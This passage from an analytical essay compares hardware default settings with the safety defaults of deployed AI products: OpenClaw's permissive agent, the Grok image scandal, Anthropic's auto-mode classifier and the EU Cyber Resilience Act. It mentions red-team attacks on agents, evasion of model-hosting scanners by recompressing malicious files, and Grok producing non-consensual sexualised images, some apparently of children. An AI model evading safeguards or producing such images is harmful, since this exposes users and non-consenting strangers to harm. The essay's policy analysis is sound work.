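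These results are more consistent with OpenClaw's description of its defaults than they seem. The settings the project tightened mostly control who can reach the agent. In the tests, the attacker had already reached it, either by writing a skill the owner installed or by being someone the agent would talk to. By default, OpenClaw still runs without a sandbox and can send messages across different apps and conversations, so an attacker who gets that far can do a lot.

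OpenClaw therefore became stricter about who could use it but stayed permissive about what it could do, which is probably what its users would want. Owners lose almost nothing by shutting out strangers, but many people install OpenClaw because it can use their files, accounts and command line.

OpenClaw appeared at least two months before the other three products in the table, one of which is a wrapper around OpenClaw. Many people may have starred OpenClaw before a safer alternative existed, so the table does not prove that users prefer the least secure agent.

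### What Grok's image tools allowed

xAI released Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, in the summer of 2025 with a "Spicy" setting for sexual content. The Verge reported that August that it had produced a topless video of Taylor Swift in response to a request that didn't mention nudity.

The larger scandal began in late December, when X, xAI's social network, let users edit any picture on the site with Grok in a few clicks, without the consent of the person pictured. Users asked Grok to put women in bikinis or transparent clothes, and it posted the results publicly. Some of the pictures showed children. In early January, Reuters watched public requests for ten minutes and counted 102 attempts to put people in bikinis. Grok fully complied with at least 21.

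The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group didn't examine the prompts, so some of the adults may have been invented or may have consented. Even if only a tenth of the images showed real people without their consent, that would be 300,000 images.

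The New York Times found that Grok posted more than 4 million images on X in the nine days from 31 December, up from roughly 300,000 in the previous nine days. Musk had helped set off the surge by sharing a picture of himself in a bikini.

### How xAI and governments responded

On 9 January, X limited Grok's image tools on the site to paying subscribers. The British government objected that this turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. The separate Grok app still let people make images without paying. On 14 January, X said Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes such as bikinis, even for subscribers. It also promised to block the creation of such images in countries where they were illegal.

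The new limits were not very reliable at first. When Reuters journalists tested Grok later in January with pictures of themselves and colleagues, it still produced sexualised images for most of their requests, including some in which they told Grok the person hadn't consented.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January and restored access after X promised better safeguards. California's attorney general, Britain's Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations that month. The investigations brought legal costs and the risk of a fine, which gave xAI a reason to tighten its settings that competition alone would not have. Opening an investigation doesn't establish that a company broke the law.

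The number of images fell sharply once X began charging for them, according to The New York Times. The change on 9 January raised the price but did not ban the images, so the drop doesn't show that users objected to a safer tool. Use of Grok as a whole doesn't seem to have fallen. The research firm Apptopia estimated that Grok had about 18% of the American chatbot market in January, up from 14% in December and 2% a year earlier, Reuters reported. However, the January figure averages the two weeks before the restrictions with the two weeks after, and most of the growth happened before the scandal began.

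### Whether the permissive settings caused the growth

OpenClaw was free, worked through messaging apps that people already had, and was the first widely known agent of its kind. Any of these could have made it popular even with stricter settings. Grok was available to everyone on a large social network, and the network's owner advertised it to his followers. Grok's new editing tool, the publicity and the loose limits all arrived within about a week, so the jump in images can't be attributed to any one of them.

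Permissiveness must have mattered for the sexualised images, though, since a stricter tool would have blocked them. The campaign group estimated that such images made up well over half of what Grok produced on X during those 11 days. It is much less clear that they brought in lasting users, rather than giving existing X users something new to do.

Another problem is that people study OpenClaw and Grok because they became popular, and ignore permissive products that failed. Suppose developers launch 80 permissive agents and 20 cautious ones, and one in ten of each kind succeeds. Eight of the ten successful agents will be permissive, even though permissiveness made no difference to any agent's chances. To detect an effect, we would need to know how many agents of each kind failed.

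Both companies' own records could provide better evidence. OpenClaw changed how it handles strangers' messages in a particular version, and many people who installed it that week probably didn't know about the change. If OpenClaw collects usage data, it could compare the share of them still using the agent a month later with the share among people who had installed it the week before. X could compare use of the image generator in countries where it blocked revealing pictures with use in countries where it didn't, as long as it looked separately at people who had never asked for such pictures. If their use didn't change, X would have lost very little of it by setting a stricter default.

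## How hardware defaults differ from defaults in deployed AI models

Motherboard makers raised Intel's power limits partly to do better in reviews, and AI vendors have a similar reason to loosen their defaults. But a processor and a deployed AI model differ in ways that affect whether the looser default wins.

### Changing a default after sale

When Intel's processors began crashing, board makers had to rely on each owner to install new firmware to lower the power limit on boards they had already sold.

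A vendor that runs an AI service on its own servers can change the default for every new session at once. When Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans, most customers on those plans got it without doing anything.

A vendor that hosts its AI model can change a default quickly after release, which makes it easier to correct a bad setting but also easier to abandon a safe one. A board maker has to pick a limit before reviewers test the board, because the reviews stay online after any later update. A hosted vendor can start with a strict default, see how many customers complain and loosen it within days, or copy a rival's looser default just as fast. It can also tighten a setting quickly after a scandal, as X did with Grok's image tools.

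The law firm CMS warns that a model provider's update can suddenly invalidate the security assumptions behind other companies' products.

Openly released models are the exception, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep that copy and control its settings, and the developer can't tighten them afterwards. This is a harder problem than old firmware because the owner of a crashing computer wants the update, while someone who chose a model for its loose limits has no reason to replace it with a stricter version.

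Some hardware may become easier to update. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, will require many products to install security updates automatically unless the user opts out. But this rule exempts products meant mainly as components of other products, and the exemption may well cover motherboards.

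### Who is harmed

When a processor fails, its owner loses work and whoever honours the warranty pays for a replacement. The owner can buy another brand next time, and a computer builder can choose more cautious settings, as Puget did. But a stranger whose photograph Grok edited was not a customer and could not take their business elsewhere. Companies therefore lose business more reliably over a bad power limit than over a bad limit on what an AI model will do to other people.

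There are exceptions in both hardware and AI. Turning off error correction on a shared graphics card can expose another customer's data, and an AI agent that deletes its owner's files harms the person who chose it. The hardware cases are most useful for understanding AI products like this agent, whose failures harm the people who chose them.

Liability can give a vendor a reason to protect people who don't own its product, as in the worked example. The Cyber Resilience Act's preamble refers to a separate European directive that makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by an unsafe product, even if they weren't at fault. A manufacturer could be liable under it for failing to provide security updates. The directive might therefore protect some non-owners as a warranty protects owners, but only if they can trace the damage to a product and the law lets them claim for that kind of loss.

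### Whether anyone can count the failures

Puget could count its failed processors each month and compare the total with earlier years, because a crash is obvious and the customer usually sends the part back. Finding the cause took much longer, but everyone knew that something was wrong.

AI failures can be harder to notice than hardware failures. If an agent leaks a password, a thief may use it months later, and the owner may never learn how the thief got it. When Anthropic compared harm under auto mode and manual approval, it used a model to grade the harm from 0 (overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (leaking a company's entire source code). These grades are a reasonable substitute for counting product returns, but they depend on the model's judgement and can miss harm that appears only after the session ends.

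Because serious accidents are rare, customers have more trouble than vendors telling which default is safer. Suppose, hypothetically, that a safe default leads to one serious accident in 100,000 sessions and a permissive default leads to two. A customer that ran 100,000 sessions with each would expect one accident with the safe default and two with the permissive one, a difference it couldn't distinguish from chance. A vendor with 10 million sessions of each would expect 100 and 200, a clear difference if it could recognise the accidents. The vendor might then know its default is safer and still struggle to convince buyers, who can't check the claim from their own experience.

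Reporting rules may help a little. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. CMS says the first warning is due within 24 hours. The reports go to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, so they won't necessarily help customers compare products, but manufacturers should tell their own users about severe incidents.

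### Whether more safety means less speed

The power a processor uses for its calculations rises roughly in proportion to its frequency times the square of its voltage. If a chip needs 5% more voltage to run 5% faster, it uses about 16% more power, because 1.05 × 1.05² is about 1.16. TechSpot's results for the Asus board fit this pattern, since power use fell by more than speed did. A board maker can give up some speed to reduce power use, or the reverse, but it can't redesign the chip to improve both.

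An AI vendor can sometimes avoid choosing between a safe default and a permissive one by giving its classifier more information. Uploading code to a company's private repository is routine, but uploading the same code to a public one may be a serious leak. Suppose one upload in 100 would leak code to a public repository. A classifier given only the command must either block or allow all 100. If its input also shows which repositories are public, it can block the leak and allow the other 99.

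After Apollo Research attacked auto mode, Anthropic strengthened it by giving its classifier more details, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would erase unsaved changes. As a result, the classifier missed fewer attacks. Anthropic didn't publish the false alarm rates before and after the change, so the test doesn't establish that auto mode also became less obstructive.

If both improve, a cautious vendor can win customers from a permissive one without loosening its default. A board maker can't do this by changing the power limit alone. This probably favours large vendors, because building and testing a good classifier takes money and data.

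There are several cases where a better classifier doesn't remove the trade-off:

- **The classifier can't see what matters.** A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may ask the same biology question in the same words. To treat them differently, the vendor has to find out who they are.
- **The user wants the harmful result.** As with sexual images of strangers, a better classifier then only makes the product worse for that user.
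- **The vendor doesn't trust anyone to make exceptions.** Auto mode's classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user with a good reason has to run the command personally or leave auto mode, which may mean giving up its other protections too.

The contrast with hardware is only partial, since Intel used microcode to reduce excess voltage without measurably slowing its processors. Some unsafe settings are mistakes, and correcting them doesn't make the product worse for the user.

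### Limits that people try to get around

Heat doesn't adapt to a power limit, so a limit that is safe for a chip today will probably still be safe next year. But a safeguard on an AI product can become weaker even if the vendor changes nothing, because people find ways around it and share them.

CMS gives the example of a site that hosts a large collection of open AI models, where security researchers found about 100 models that ran malicious code as soon as someone loaded them. The site scans its models for such code, but an attacker could get past the scanners just by compressing the file in a different format.

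Attackers' ability to adapt also limits what a good test result can prove. Every attack by Trajectory Labs failed against the Claude models tested in auto mode, but the attacks had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't tested. An attacker who can practise on the current model may do better. The test also used only 72 different attacks. If they were a random sample of similar attacks, the share of such attacks that could succeed might still be as high as about 4%, at a 95% confidence level.

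A vendor with a safe default therefore has to keep paying to find new attacks and repair the safeguard, while a permissive rival can save the money. The Cyber Resilience Act would impose some of this cost on every vendor it covers. According to the law firm Orrick's summary of the European Commission's guidance, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), manufacturers have to check whether new threats require different tests, not just repeat the same ones.

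People who want to misuse an AI product can switch to a more permissive one, so a strict vendor might lose them without preventing any harm. By contrast, a board with conservative power limits protects its owner whatever other companies sell.

This difference is really between accidents and attacks, and hardware has to deal with both, as the Rowhammer attacks on Nvidia's graphics cards showed.

### Who can set one default for all rivals

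Every motherboard for an Intel processor needs a chip from Intel, so Intel could press all the board makers to restore its limits. A common limit also helps cautious makers, because they don't fall behind in reviews for lowering their limits if their rivals do the same. Even so, Intel tolerated the raised limits for years, and board makers first responded with profiles that didn't match.

No AI company has this much influence over its industry. Anthropic can apply its classifiers to every developer who uses Claude Fable, but a developer who objects can switch to another company's model or download an open one. A government can set a minimum standard for all vendors that sell in its territory, whichever model they use.

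### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to supply products "with a secure by default configuration" and to let users reset a product to its original state. The rule covers the settings a product ships with and doesn't stop users from loosening them later.

The Act requires each manufacturer to assess the risks of its own product and choose secure settings accordingly. It doesn't list which settings are secure. Orrick says the guidance doesn't let manufacturers base this assessment on cost, commercial strategy or their own tolerance for risk. A manufacturer therefore couldn't justify an insecure default by pointing out that its rivals have one too.

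It is unclear whether a coding agent that runs commands without asking would count as secure by default. A vendor might argue that a sandbox or classifier protects users better than approval prompts do. The Commission's guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

The Act covers hardware and software that people would normally or foreseeably connect to a device or network. The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) gives motherboards as an example. But the Act might not have prevented the raised power limits, because it deals with cybersecurity, and a setting that wears out a processor isn't obviously a security risk. The Act is more likely to apply to a graphics card with error correction turned off, since this lets one program attack another. The secure-by-default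 rule doesn't decide whether a chatbot may write abusive messages or edit photographs of strangers.

The secure-by-default rule applies from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them. A software update can count as a substantial modification if it increases the cybersecurity risk. A vendor that loosened a security setting through an update might therefore have to prove again that its product complies, which would make loosening the setting slower and more expensive.

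Breaking the rule can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €500 million.

The main exceptions are:

- **Tailor-made products.** A manufacturer and a business customer can explicitly agree to different settings for a product made for that customer's particular purpose. A standard business subscription probably wouldn't qualify.
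- **Products with their own rules.** These include medical devices, motor vehicles, certified aviation products and marine equipment. Products made only for defence or national security are also exempt.
- **Unfinished software.** A vendor can release a test version for as long as it needs to gather feedback, but has to assess the risks first and meet the security requirements as far as possible.
- **Free and open-source software that nobody monetises.** Charging for the software brings it under the Act. So does using it to make money from other services, or requiring users' personal data for most purposes other than security.

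Under the open-source exception, a free agent project could keep permissive settings that a commercial rival had to tighten. But a company that built the free agent into a product it sold would have to make the whole product comply, according to Orrick.

The Act also bars EU members from adding their own cybersecurity requirements for selling the products it covers. Governments and companies can still demand stricter settings in the products they buy for their own use.

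### Whether the Act reaches hosted AI services

The Act generally doesn't cover a service that people use only through a browser. According to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, coverage depends on where the software runs. An app or other program that someone installs is a product, but browser access alone doesn't make software a product.

The vendor's servers can still fall under the Act as part of an installed product. This happens if the manufacturer is responsible for the software on those servers and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. The European Union's text gives the example of a mobile app that depends on its manufacturer's database. For AI products, the rules seem to lead to these results, although no court has confirmed them:

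| Product | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Chatbot used only in a browser | Outside |
| The same vendor's phone app | App covered, along with the servers it needs |
| Installed coding agent that uses its own vendor's model | Program covered, and probably the model service too |
| Installed coding agent that uses another company's model | Program covered, but usually not the other company's service |
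| Free, open-source agent that nobody monetises | Outside |

The same model could therefore be covered when someone uses it through an app but not in a browser. In the fourth case, the company that sells the agent is still responsible for how it builds the outside model into its product. CMS says this is true whether the model is open or comes through a commercial provider.

A vendor could avoid the rule by moving an agent from the user's computer to its own servers and offering it only through a browser. This might make some users safer anyway, because the agent would no longer have direct access to everything on their computers.

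Other laws may still apply to hosted services. An EU directive on network security covers medium-sized and larger cloud companies, and European privacy law requires data protection by default. AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements if they fall within that second act's scope. Orrick reports that the Commission may publish more guidance on how the two acts interact.

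### Which hardware lessons carry over

| Lesson from hardware | Does it apply to deployed AI models? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A safer setting can lower a product's place in a ranking | Yes | Safeguards lowered Claude Fable's scores on some tests, and a small lead can disappear |
| A company that pays for failures has a reason to be cautious | Yes, where the vendor or buyer bears the loss | Strangers often bear the loss from AI misuse |
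| A cautious default can coexist with a faster optional mode | Partly | The option satisfies demanding users but may put other people at risk |
| Crashes and returns reveal a bad setting | Mostly no | AI harms may be rare, delayed or hard to trace |
| More speed requires a less safe setting | Only sometimes | A better-informed classifier can reduce both missed dangers and false alarms |
| A safe limit stays safe | No, where people try to defeat it | Attackers adapt, and misusers can move to a looser product |
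| One supplier can press all its customers to restore a limit | No | Developers can choose among several model providers and open models |
| Customers will pay enough for reliability to make caution profitable | Untested | Puget survives with cautious settings, but no comparable sales data exist for AI defaults |
| A warranty on the faster mode makes the vendor set its limits carefully | Untested | No AI vendor discussed here offers an equivalent of Intel's warranty on its faster profile |
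| A legal minimum can stop rivals from competing through unsafe defaults | Untested | The EU's secure-by-default rule doesn't apply until December 2027 |
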